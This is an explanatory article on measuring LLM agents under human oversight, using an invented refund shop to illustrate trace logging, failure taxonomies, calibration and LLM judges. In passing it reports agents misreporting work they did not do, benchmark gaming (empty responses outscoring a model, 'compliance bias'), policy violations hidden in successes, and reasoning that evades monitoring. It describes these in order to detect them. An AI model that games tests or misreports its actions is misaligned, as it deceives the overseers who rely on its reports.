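# How to observe and compare LLM agents in multi-stage decisions under human oversight

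## Agents, decision stages and the points where people step in

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text in response to text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop with tools. It chooses an action, such as a database search or a payment, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is done or a stopping rule ends the run. Companies already use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and they often keep a person in the process where mistakes have serious consequences. To judge whether this arrangement works, evaluators need to examine the result, how the system handled uncertainty, what information carried over from one stage to the next, and whether the person's check stopped anything.

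### From a single prompt to an agent

When a user asks a single prompted model a question, the model returns an answer and nothing else in the world changes. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model a "static oracle", because it receives no new information after the prompt. The paper contrasts this with a flight-booking agent, which can ask about dates, query a database and then book, with each reply changing the best next move. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has a loop of planning, acting and observing.

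The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. Reid and colleagues call the part that runs the loop the "harness" and keep "scaffold" for the added tools and memory, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words interchangeably. The broader sense of "scaffold", which includes the harness, suits measurement better because any test of an agent tests the model and its scaffold together.

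### A refund system in four stages

Take an invented online shop that sells kitchen appliances and handles refund claims with agents. A customer writes that her coffee machine broke after five weeks and that she wants her $180 back. The work has four stages, each a group of steps with its own task and output:

1. Read the claim, and produce a short record of the customer, the order, the fault and the sum she wants.
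2. Gather records: the order, the delivery date, any earlier refunds and the shop's refund policy.
3. Recommend full payment, part payment or refusal, with reasons.
4. Pay, by a call to the payment tool. A payments officer must approve each payment before money leaves the shop.

A step is smaller than a stage. It is one action and the observation that comes back, such as a search for the order and the order record. A handoff passes work from one stage or agent to the next, for example with a note that reads "order confirmed, under warranty, no earlier refund". One agent could run all four stages, or each stage could have its own agent.

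Reid and colleagues asked firms about their practice in mid-2026 and found that some tightly controlled customer-facing systems consist of stages like these. Often only one agent is active at a time, and it receives the full original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The invented shop is less careful and passes on a half-page summary instead.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a notation that makes the later measurements easier to state. Write s_0 for the starting state, here the customer's message and the agent's instructions. Write a_t for the action at step t and o_t for the observation it brings back. The history after step t is then

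h_t = (s_0, a_1, o_1, …, a_t, o_t)

and the whole sequence up to the last step is the trajectory. (The stored record of a trajectory, as a reviewer can read it, is a trace.) In the gathering stage for the coffee machine, a_1 might be a search for the order and o_1 the order record showing a price of $180. Then a_2 opens the refund policy, and o_2 is a page with a blank where the limit for coffee machines should be. The limit is the most the shop will refund in cash for that type of product. Whatever the agent does as a_3, it has only h_2 to go on.

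The final outcome, Y, equals 1 if the right customer ends up with the right amount and 0 otherwise. Y measures the whole task rather than any single step, so an agent can open the wrong order, correct itself and still finish with Y = 1. Y is also separate from the agent's closing message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that announces a flight booking, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An agent can report a refund that never went out because, as Oh and colleagues point out in their formal model, it has no direct access to the database and learns the database's state only through tool calls.

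### Five forms of human contact

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft in which a person can step into a run in five ways. The refund shop could use all of them.

1. Review of a plan. Before the work begins, the agent shows the officer its intended steps, and she adds "check whether we already sent a replacement". In Magentic-UI the plan is an editable list in ordinary language, and execution starts only when the user accepts it.
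2. Approval of one action. An approval prompt asks the officer to allow or refuse a payment of $180.
3. A question from the agent. The policy page has no limit for coffee machines, so the agent asks what it is.
4. Interruption by the person. The officer notices that the agent has opened the file of another customer with the same surname. She stops the run and corrects it.
5. A check of the final answer. When the case is closed, the officer reads the result and, if something looks odd, goes back through the steps.

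Whether people catch a problem in time depends largely on who has to notice it and when. Plan review and payment approval happen at points the shop fixed in advance, even when nobody suspects a problem. The agent asks a question only if it notices a gap in what it knows, and a person can interrupt only if they are watching. Plan review can't catch the missing limit because nobody has opened the policy page yet. The final check could reveal an overpayment, but only after the customer has the money.

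When an agent requests approval at fixed points, users can stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this happening over time with Claude Code, a coding agent that by default requests approval before it runs commands or changes files. When an agent can interrupt with questions, it is hard to determine when it should do so. Mozannar and colleagues had no ground truth for the right moment, so they settled on a rule by trying the system out. They instructed their lead agent to interrupt the user only for clarification or help, and only after other agents had failed.

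### Three behaviours to measure

Handling of uncertainty is what an agent does when it lacks something it needs. Lin and colleagues stress that different kinds of doubt call for different responses: a clarifying question for an ambiguous request, a search or a referral to someone else for a missing fact, and a second query for an unreliable tool. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) sort the gaps by what the next action requires. In the refund shop, the blank policy page leaves a specification gap because the agent lacks information it needs to make a payment call safely. If the payment tool times out and the agent cannot tell whether the money was sent, there is a verification gap, and the agent should make one limited check before doing anything else. If the officer has not consented to the payment, there is an authority gap. A confidence score of 60% could accompany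 any of these gaps, so the officer could not tell from the score alone what to do.

The second behaviour, coordination across stages, concerns whether a finding from one stage reaches the next in usable form. Suppose the gathering stage records "limit not found" but the half-page summary leaves it out. The recommending stage then receives a file with no sign of the gap, so its recommendation may follow correctly from the file and still be wrong.

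Interaction with oversight includes whether the agent brings the right matters to the officer, with enough information for her to judge them. It also includes whether she stops faulty payments and whether her answers change what the system does. If an approval prompt contains only the amount and the customer's name, even a conscientious officer has little chance of discovering that nobody knew the limit.

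In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) propose a finer set of six decisions that an agent may face: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm and recover. Most of them belong to the first and third behaviours. Stopping is the right decision when, for example, the refund has already gone out. They score these decisions and the quality of the trajectory separately from task success. They also rated fifteen existing benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that each covers only one aspect of behaviour. A coding benchmark, for instance, may test whether a patch fixes a fault but not whether the agent asked when the request was unclear.

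### Calibration, precision and recall

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often statements with that confidence prove right. Lin and colleagues write this as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, meaning that when the reported confidence c is p, a share p of cases succeed.

Suppose an agent makes 30 refund recommendations, 20 with 90% confidence and 10 with 60% confidence. If 18 of the 20 and 6 of the 10 prove right, the agent is perfectly calibrated. If only 12 of the 20 had been right, it would have been overconfident on those by 30 percentage points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages these gaps, weighting each by its number of cases. In the second case it is 20/30 × 0.30 + 10/30 × 0 = 0.20.

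Calibration alone does not make a confidence figure useful. A second agent could give 80% confidence to all 30 claims and get 24 right, so it would also be perfectly calibrated. But if the officer has time to check only ten claims, with the first agent she would check the ten at 60% and find four of the six errors. With the second, she would have to choose at random and would find two on average. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 or 0), reflects this. It is 0.14 for the first agent and 0.16 for the second, and lower is better.

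These calculations treat each recommendation as a single statement. Confidence over a whole run is harder to estimate because errors at different steps are not independent.

Precision and recall measure how well an agent or a person picks out certain cases from many. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the questions an agent asks. Precision is the share of those questions that concern a real blocker, which is a gap that must be settled before the action can rightly go ahead. Recall is the share of blockers that the questions resolve. Suppose a batch of claims contains ten blockers and the agent asks eight questions. Six each settle a different blocker, and two concern facts already in the file. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. Neither measure is worth much alone, because an agent can raise its recall by asking many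 unnecessary questions. An agent that asked 40 questions about the same batch, nine of which each settled a different blocker, would have 90% recall but only about 23% precision, and the claims officer would have 40 questions to answer instead of eight.

Precision and recall can also describe the officer's decisions. If 10 of 100 proposed payments are faulty and she refuses 12, of which 8 are faulty, her precision is 67% (8 of 12) and her recall, or catch rate, is 80% (8 of 10).

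### A lucky guess

Two agents each handle the coffee machine case. The first finds that the policy page leaves the limit blank, assumes it is $200 because that is the limit for microwaves, and recommends payment. The second asks the officer, who answers that the limit is $200. She approves both payments. In both runs the customer receives $180, the case closes and Y = 1.

An endpoint measure scores only the final result or action, so it gives these two agents the same score. A process measure scores the steps along the way, so it would distinguish them at the third step. The difference would cost money on a claim for a $180 product whose limit is $150.

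Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a real example, a database test in AgentBench that compares the final table with a correct copy, so an agent that correctly guessed a missing record number scores the same as one that verified it. Trinh and colleagues make the same complaint about well-known coding tests. Asking the officer can even lower an agent's score. Suppose the guess is right on 7 claims in 10, but the officer's answer arrives before the test's step limit on only 6 in 10. If unfinished runs count as failures, the guessing agent scores 70% and the asking agent 60%. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the resulting incentive to proceed without justification "compliance bias". They also cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, more than GPT-4o. The refund shop would have the same problem with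 claims it should refuse, because an agent that did nothing would leave the correct final state.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models on the airline and retail parts of τ-bench, where simulated customers request changes, returns and refunds under a written policy. Their stricter score counted a success only if the agent also followed the policy, described it correctly, had done what it reported, quoted the records accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of successes failed at least one of these conditions. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on the ordinary score but lost by 16% to 27% on the stricter one.

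Newer models have overtaken these three, so the percentages are poor guides to current agents. The judge's reliability is also in question because it was GPT-5, one of the models under test. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had marked as faulty and agreed with about 94% to 95% of its verdicts. Its precision is therefore good, but measuring its recall would require reading the runs it had passed. The strict score also treats every violation alike, so a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden refund. Still, the change in ranking is hard to dismiss, and a buyer choosing between two systems would want to know about it more than anything else here.

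Anthropic's engineers reasonably object to process scoring that requires particular tool calls in a particular order. They have found such tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. In one airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written after finding a policy loophole that served the customer better. The engineers advise that it is often better to grade what an agent produces than the path it takes. Yet their own sample test for a refund agent does both. It checks that the refund went through, and also that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the amount to $100 or less.

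The sample test seems a better guide than the slogan. The shop's agent can read the order before or after the policy, as long as somebody knows the limit before the money leaves. A process measure can test for that condition without prescribing the sequence of steps.

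## Recording and labelling each step of a run

To apply a process measure, an evaluator needs a trace that records enough of the run to judge it, and labels that other people would apply in much the same way. If the refund shop keeps only what its agents wrote, anyone investigating a doubtful payment will find a sensible note and recommendation followed by an approval, which isn't enough to judge the run.

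### What a trace has to hold

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much missing parts of a trace affect the diagnosis of failures. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. In each run, experts marked the component responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. An LLM-based tool then tried to identify both, given the task's correct answer. With complete traces, it identified the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered the figure for steps to 19%, so the inputs accounted for most of that loss.

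For the run as a whole, their format stores the task, the system's design, and each agent's role, prompt and tools. For every step, it stores the agent's identity, everything the agent received and produced, and a log of each tool call with its arguments, result and status. In the refund shop, the input field would matter most, because a reader has to compare the half-page summary with the policy page to discover that the summary omits the blank limit.

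A log can show that a run failed without showing where the failure began. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built 216 synthetic traces in which one component selects a reference to the wrong record, a later component updates that record, and a final check finds the mismatch. They gave several versions of the traces to five LLMs. In two versions, which kept only the fields that map directly onto the common logging standards OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, the models detected almost every failure but found the step where it started in at most 0.5% of cases. When every field was visible, they found that step in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. When only the reference selected by each component was hidden, none of the models found it in any case. These results suggest that "status: failed" and a list of tool names are not enough to diagnose a failure. They don't show that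 the standards themselves are inadequate, because the traces contain only one kind of fault and a company can add its own fields to a standard log.

Neither format has a dedicated place for the human part of the run, which a system under human oversight needs. The trace should hold each question or approval prompt, exactly what the person could see when she answered, her reply, and the times of both. The times distinguish an approval after six seconds from one after six minutes, and the contents of the screen help show whether she overlooked a fault or had no chance of seeing it. The trace should also include any reasoning the model writes out, but this record is incomplete because recent models solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

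### The coffee machine claim as a trace

Suppose the limit for coffee machines turns out to be $150, so that a refund of $180 is $30 too much. A usable trace of the run, with an evaluator's labels in the last column, might look like this:

| Step and time | Agent | Input | Action | What came back | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10:02:05 | Gathering | Claim record | Search for the order | $180, delivered five weeks ago, no earlier refund | Valid |
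| 2, 10:02:09 | Gathering | Claim record, order | Open the refund policy | Page with the coffee machine limit blank | Valid |
| 3, 10:02:15 | Gathering | Claim record, order, policy page | Send a note: "order confirmed, under warranty, no earlier refund" | Note delivered | Should have asked; note omits the blank limit |
| 4, 10:02:22 | Recommending | Claim record, note | Recommend full payment | Recommendation delivered | Fits the file, but nobody checked the limit |
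| 5, 10:02:24 | Payment | Recommendation | Show the officer a prompt with the customer's name and "$180" | "Approve", at 10:02:30 | Prompt gives no sign of the gap |
| 6, 10:02:31 | Payment | Recommendation, approval | Call the payment tool | $180 paid | Wrong final state |

Under Chen and colleagues' rule, if a later component is responsible for catching a mistake, the run is recoverable until that component misses it, and the miss is the decisive step. Most readers would blame step 3, but if the shop's instructions require the recommending agent to confirm the limit, the decisive step is step 4. The trace is the same either way, and two careful annotators who had not agreed on the rule could choose different steps.

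### Decisions and mistakes

The label on step 3 has two halves because the agent made the wrong decision (it went ahead when it should have asked) and also produced a defective piece of work. For the first half, Mazaheri and Mazaheri have the six control decisions of AgentAtlas:

| Right decision | When it would apply in the refund shop | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The order number is in the claim | Asking for facts already in the file |
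| Ask | The policy page has no limit | Picking an answer and going on |
| Refuse | A caller wants another customer's card details | Treating the request as routine |
| Stop | The refund has already gone out | Carrying on or looping |
| Confirm | Money is about to leave the shop | Paying without consent |
| Recover | The agent has opened the wrong order | Continuing from the wrong order |

Mazaheri and Mazaheri classify mistakes made during a run using nine categories from AgentRx, a Microsoft Research project on debugging agents. An agent may misread the goal, choose the wrong tool, give the right tool a wrong argument, misread a result, break a constraint, fail to recover from an earlier mistake, continue past a sensible stopping point, trust malicious content from outside, or work from stale or contaminated memory. They also add separate labels for the kind of mistake and for its consequence,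 such as a privacy leak, a wrong final state or no harm. Separate labels are useful to the shop because the same omission costs $30 on a coffee machine and nothing on a $90 toaster.

They rate each of the fifteen benchmarks from 0 to 2 on six aspects of behaviour. Nine benchmarks get full marks for testing tool use, three for diagnosing trajectories, two (τ-bench and ToolSandbox) for control decisions, one for memory and none for efficiency. None of the six aspects covers what a human overseer does. The counts are rough, because no second rater scored the benchmarks independently, and three of the fifteen benchmarks listed in the paper's text are replaced by others in its score table.

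Listing the permitted labels in the prompt can change a result. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,342 short cases with answers, then gave the cases to eight models twice, once with the labels listed and once without. When the list was left out, a keyword rule, with a small model as a fallback, translated the replies into labels. Without the list, average accuracy on control decisions fell modestly, from 92% to 88% for the four closed models and from 84% to 78% for the four open-weight ones. For trajectory failures, agreement with the answer key dropped by 15 to 40 percentage points, and every model ended between 54% and 62%. GPT-5.4-mini ranked seventh of eight with the list and first without it, although its lead of 0.2 points was meaningless.

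The models may have been unable to diagnose the failures and relied on the list for hints, or some of their free descriptions may have been right and the translation wrong. Nobody checked the translation properly, and no person validated the answer key. The experiment is still a good reason to report whether an LLM judge saw a list of labels, and to read some of its free descriptions before finalizing the list.

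### Failures between agents

None of the nine categories quite fits the note at step 3. The gathering agent used the right tool, and there is no sign that it misread the page. It left something out of a message to another agent, and AgentAtlas mainly covers agents working alone.

MAST, a failure taxonomy for multi-agent systems, has a label for exactly this. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, derived it from runs of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

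- Specification, which the October 2025 version renames "system design issues". An agent may disobey the task, repeat steps or lose the conversation history.
- Misalignment between agents. An agent may withhold information, ignore another agent's input or fail to ask for clarification.
- Verification. The system may stop too early, or approve a result that is wrong.

In the refund run, withheld information and failure to ask both apply at step 3, and poor verification applies later. MAST allows several labels per run because an annotator answers yes or no for each of the 14 failure modes. The published dataset, *MAD*, holds 1,642 traces labelled this way. Each answer covers the whole trace, so a shop that wants to know which agent to repair also has to record the step where each failure occurred.

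A run can succeed and still receive a MAST label. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs by three newer models. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, and in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs and 50% of its successful ones. A label on a successful run may still mark a real weakness, such as the lucky guess about the $200 limit, but counting these labels can't show how often a system gets the wrong result.

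Three MAST modes (lost history, conversation resets and repeated steps) also assume that agents share a process. They do not arise in the teams described in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), where agents keep private records and work for different parties. These teams fail in other ways that MAST has no name for, such as an agent never discovering that another had the needed capability. An evaluator who used only MAST could miss these failures and conclude that the team had behaved well.

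### Comparing an agent with people

Failure labels need somebody to decide what counts as a failure. Another approach is to record people doing the same job and see where the agent departs from them. Das, Le and colleagues (2025), in *LawFlow*, did this for the legal work of setting up a small business. Law students advised clients played by computer science students, and a web tool logged their notes, searches, edits and reasons. Two models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, received the same ten scenarios and chose the next step at each point, without carrying the steps out. The comparison runs on three levels, from a single choice up to the order of whole subtasks:

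| Level | Measure | Law students | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | Chose the same type of business entity as the students | – | 70% | 60% |
| Within a subtask | Planned steps covered: gathering client information | 74% | 69% | 44% |
| Within a subtask | Planned steps covered: drafting the agreement | 40% | 96% | 68% |
| Within a subtask | Planned steps covered: tax (optional) | 39% | 85% | 19% |
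| Between subtasks | Order of work | Returned from the recommendation to gathering information in 30% of scenarios | First four subtasks in order in all scenarios | First four subtasks in order in 40% of scenarios |

The students and the models differed most clearly in the order of their work. Students went back to earlier steps an average of 13 times per scenario according to the paper's table, or 17.5 times according to its text, while the models almost never did. Das and colleagues take this as a sign of rigid reasoning in LLMs, but the set-up could also explain it. The students were talking to somebody who could reveal a new fact at any moment. The models had to imagine their side of the client conversation, so they had less reason to go back. Both models are also nearly two years old, so the figures don't describe the agents a company would buy today.

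o1 agreed with the students in seven scenarios (70%) and R1 in six (60%), but the students were not practising lawyers, so these match rates aren't accuracy rates. To interpret them, one would need to know how often two students choose the same type of entity for the same client. Coverage is also hard to interpret, because most of the scenarios involved little tax complexity. The students who skipped tax steps were probably using their time well, and o1's 85% coverage may reflect wasted effort.

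Das and colleagues state that several routes through a case can be valid. They trained a small model on eight of the human workflows to flag steps that the students would have been unlikely to take. A move from identifying contract clauses to asking routine tax questions was 29 standard deviations from the norm. They offer such flags as prompts for review, which seems right because, with only eight examples to learn from, an unusual step may just be one that those students happened not to need.

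A run with an error can even be closer to a human path than a run without one. Levenshtein distance, which Das and colleagues use, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose the payments officer would handle the coffee machine claim in the sequence *order, policy, ask, recommend, pay*. An agent that reads the policy before the order does nothing wrong but has a distance of 2, while an agent that leaves out *ask* overpays the customer and has a distance of 1.

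A checklist avoids this if its questions cover what had to happen but not the order. For *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote 133 yes-or-no questions for 20 research tasks, and the score is the share answered yes. In one task, GPT-4.1 had to total the points of some Formula One drivers. It got the answer right but lost marks for adding the numbers without the code tool. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for following the procedure but got the answer wrong. The checklist score and the correctness of the answer therefore measure different things, though requiring a code tool to add five numbers is the kind of rigidity that Anthropic's engineers warn about.

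### When annotators disagree

Raw agreement between annotators flatters them when failures are rare. Suppose two people check 100 traces for withheld information. Both answer yes for 6 and no for 88, and each answers yes alone for 3. They agree on 94%, but they would agree on most traces even if they answered at random, because both nearly always answer no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

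Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person answers yes. Each person answers yes for 9 of the 100 traces, so p_e = 0.09² + 0.91² ≈ 0.84, and κ ≈ (0.94 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84), or about 0.63 using the unrounded values. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Cemri and colleagues report a high kappa of 0.88 for MAST, from three annotators who labelled 15 traces after discussing the definitions. This shows that trained people can apply the definitions after such discussion. The figure does not apply to the dataset of 1,642 traces, most of which an LLM labelled. Mazaheri and Mazaheri conflate the 15-trace result with the larger dataset when they cite MAST as 1,600 human-annotated traces with a kappa of 0.88, which could lead readers to trust the dataset more than they should.

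Chen and colleagues measured agreement before their annotators conferred. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the decisive step. The step is probably harder to agree on because naming it requires judging when the run could still have succeeded.

Some of the disagreement is only about which of two neighbouring steps to mark. In the AgentAtlas experiment, the models picked the exact step marked in the answer key in 9% to 15% of cases, but came within one step in 77% to 94%. Mazaheri and Mazaheri suspect that the key marks the decision that caused an error, while models often mark the observation that revealed it. In the refund trace, the decision would be the note at step 3 and the observation would be the blank page at step 2. A one-sentence written rule about which to mark, with an example, might remove much of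 this disagreement.

### When an LLM does the labelling

Few evaluators can have people read thousands of traces, so most labels will come from a model. The MAST labeller reached a kappa of 0.77 against human annotators and found 77% of the failures they had marked, so any count based on its labels would miss the other 23%. If it also misses some kinds of failure more often than others, a comparison between two systems could be misleading even when the same model labels both.

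Narrower questions help an LLM judge label runs reliably. In Gritta and colleagues' study, the judge matched human answers 94% to 99% of the time, and chance cannot account for much of that agreement, since between 44% and 83% of the answers were yes. A judge can check the record to see whether an agent used a search tool, but to decide whether the agent withheld information, it must also work out what the other agent needed to know. The study was small, however, and its main judge, GPT-4.1, was also one of the models being evaluated.

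Judges of finished documents also tend to treat omissions as mistakes. When Das and colleagues had LLMs assess agreements that the law students had written, the models often objected to missing operational details. A legal expert and the students defended leaving them out because such details belong in other documents. Similarly, if the shop requires a photograph of the fault only for claims over $500, a judge would be wrong to mark down every refund file without one.

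Before trusting a judge, the shop could have two people independently label 50 runs without seeing the judge's answers. The sample has to include runs that the judge passed, so that the labels can reveal faults it missed. It should also include some traces with too little evidence to support an answer. Zhu and Pu tested models on such traces, using pairs that looked identical to the model but had faults in different places, so that no reader could know which component was at fault. Instructing the models to check whether the evidence supported a single origin reduced unfounded answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three of the five models. The other two named a faulty component every time.

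## Measuring confidence over a whole run

The labels on a trace explain a failure after it has happened. The refund shop also wants a warning while the agent is still working, so that the payments officer can spend her time on the claims most likely to go wrong. This requires estimating, partway through a run, the chance that the whole run will succeed. Lin and colleagues write this estimate as R̂(h_t), because it can use only the history h_t up to step t. It differs from the agent's confidence in its latest action. An agent can be almost certain that it opened the right policy page and still have little chance of paying the right amount.

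### Five sources of doubt

Lin and colleagues sort an agent's uncertainty into five sources. Two of them, ambiguous requests and missing knowledge, also affect a single model responding to a prompt. The other three appear once a model uses tools, works in steps or exchanges messages with other agents.

| Source of doubt | Example in the refund shop | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | A customer wants "my money back" on an order of two appliances | Ask her which appliance she means |
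| Missing knowledge | The agent does not know the limit for coffee machines | Search for it, or refer the decision to someone who knows |
| Unreliable tool | Two searches return different delivery dates | Repeat the query or check another source |
| Accumulated error | The agent misread the order number at the start, so every later step concerns the wrong order | Go back and plan again, as early as possible |
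| Other agents | The recommending agent accepts a confident but unsupported claim that the machine is under warranty | Weigh the claim by its evidence, and keep any dissent on record |

A response that doesn't fit the source of the doubt wastes effort and leaves the doubt in place. For example, the agent can't learn which appliance the customer meant by searching a database, and the customer can't tell it the shop's refund limit. The categories overlap, since an unreliable tool may cause the accumulated error. Agreement between agents is weak evidence that they are right, because agents with similar training can make the same mistake.

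### Three scores and what they miss

Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score compare confidence with results. A third common score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

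The agent in the earlier example made 20 recommendations at 90% confidence, of which 18 were right, and 10 at 60%, of which 6 were right. Its 24 successes and 6 failures form 144 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 72 pairs, the two tie in 60, and the failure has the higher confidence in 12. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (72 + 30) / 144, or about 0.71. The agent that gave 80% to every claim scores only 0.5, although it was perfectly calibrated. AUROC also does not detect miscalibration. If the first agent had reported 45% and 30% instead of 90% and 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.71, although its confidence figures would be far too low.

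ECE and the Brier score are harder to use on long runs because they need a correctness label for every prediction, and few datasets label each step. Both also average over the run, so they don't show whether the errors in confidence came at the start or the end. ECE depends on how the confidence scores are grouped, too. AUROC can be misleading when run length varies, because long runs tend to fail more often. A confidence score that simply falls as the run goes on will then appear to predict failure, even if it gives no more information about the task than a step count.

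### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Multiplying the confidence figures of a run's steps can give a wrong estimate of the chance that the run succeeds, even when every figure is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin example.

In one example, an agent's run has two steps and succeeds only if both steps succeed. A single toss of a fair coin, hidden from the agent, determines the outcome of both steps.

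- Suppose both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each succeeds half the time, so an agent that reports 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time.
- Now suppose step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails. Each still succeeds half the time, so 50% is still calibrated, and the product is again 25%. The run never succeeds.

The agent reports the same two figures in both cases, while the true chance of success is 50% in one and zero in the other. So no rule that uses the step figures alone can be right in both. This also applies to the rules in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which take the last, the average or the lowest confidence in the run. The missing information is how the steps' outcomes depend on each other. For two steps with success rates p1 and p2, and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the exact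 figure is

Pr(both succeed) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

If both steps succeed 90% of the time, each square root is 0.3. Independent steps have ρ = 0, so the chance that both succeed is 0.81. With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. A positive correlation raises the chance because failures tend to fall in the same runs, so fewer runs contain a failure. The refund shop should expect some correlation, because if the claim record contains the wrong order number, the search, the policy check and the recommendation will all go wrong.

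With more than two steps, pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate the chance that the whole run succeeds. The exact calculation multiplies the chance that step 1 succeeds by the chance that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 did, then by the chance that step 3 succeeds given that both did, and so on. This assumes that no later step repairs an earlier failure, but an agent may open the wrong order, notice and go back.

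Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They compared the product of the steps' average success rates with the share of runs that had no bad step so far. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the product was 49% after 20 steps, while the actual share was 62%. After 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual share was 27%. Multiplying the success rates underestimated the share here, as the formula predicts for positive correlation.

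In practice, though, evaluators multiply the confidences an agent reports for each step, and these are often too high. In a companion experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Its calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, the overconfidence term was 0.468 and the dependence term was 0.048. For short runs with an overconfident agent, correcting the confidence at each step matters far more than modelling how the steps depend on each other. The ALFWorld figures suggest that dependence can't be neglected in long runs.

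### What counts as a successful step

These results depend on what counts as a successful step. One convention counts a step as successful if it achieves its local goal. Another, which Lin and colleagues call the survival convention, counts it as successful if the run can still end well afterwards. The first failure can fall several steps apart under the two conventions. In the coffee machine trace, the note at step 3 fails its local goal because it doesn't mention the blank limit. Under a strict reading of the survival convention, the note succeeds because somebody could still have asked about the limit, and the first failure is the payment at step 6, when the extra $30 leaves the shop.

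Local goals are easy to judge, since a reader can usually decide from the step and its result. But the results don't combine into a verdict on the run, as the coin example shows. Survival labels do, because by definition the run succeeds exactly when every step has kept success possible. With these labels, step 1 in the second coin case would count as a failure even on heads, because heads guarantees that step 2 will fail. A confidence of 50% would therefore no longer be calibrated.

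Nobody can observe during a run whether success is still possible. One approximation, borrowed from research on mathematical reasoning, is to restart the agent many times from the same point and count how often it succeeds. This is expensive, and the shop could do it only in a copy of its systems, because in the live systems the agent could pay the same refund repeatedly.

Even two local labels can produce different correlations on the same runs. In ALFWorld, a planning program can calculate how many actions remain before the goal. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between the success of a Qwen3.5-9B step and whether the run had been clean up to that point. The correlation was 0.04 when a step counted as successful unless it increased the number of remaining actions, and 0.40 when it had to reduce that number. Evaluators who report such a correlation should state which label they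 used.

### Reading confidence at checkpoints

Trajectory-Checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE), which Lin and colleagues propose, avoids step labels altogether. It compares the confidence at points along a run with the run's final outcome, so it needs only one verdict per run. This makes it usable on most existing tests, since Oh and colleagues found that only 4 of 44 agent benchmarks label every turn. The calculation has six steps:

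1. Run a set of tasks to the end, and record the outcome Y of each (1 for success, 0 for failure).
2. Choose the checkpoints by a rule that does not depend on the agent's confidence, such as "after every step".
3. At each checkpoint, record R̂(h_t), for example by asking the agent how likely its final answer is to be right.
4. Pair each estimate with the outcome of its run. A run with six checkpoints gives six pairs, all with the same Y.
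5. Sort the pairs into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
6. In each bin, find the gap between the average estimate and the share of pairs with Y = 1. Then average the gaps, weighting each by its number of pairs.

With n_m pairs in bin m and n pairs in total, this is

TC-ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · | average Y in bin m − average R̂ in bin m |

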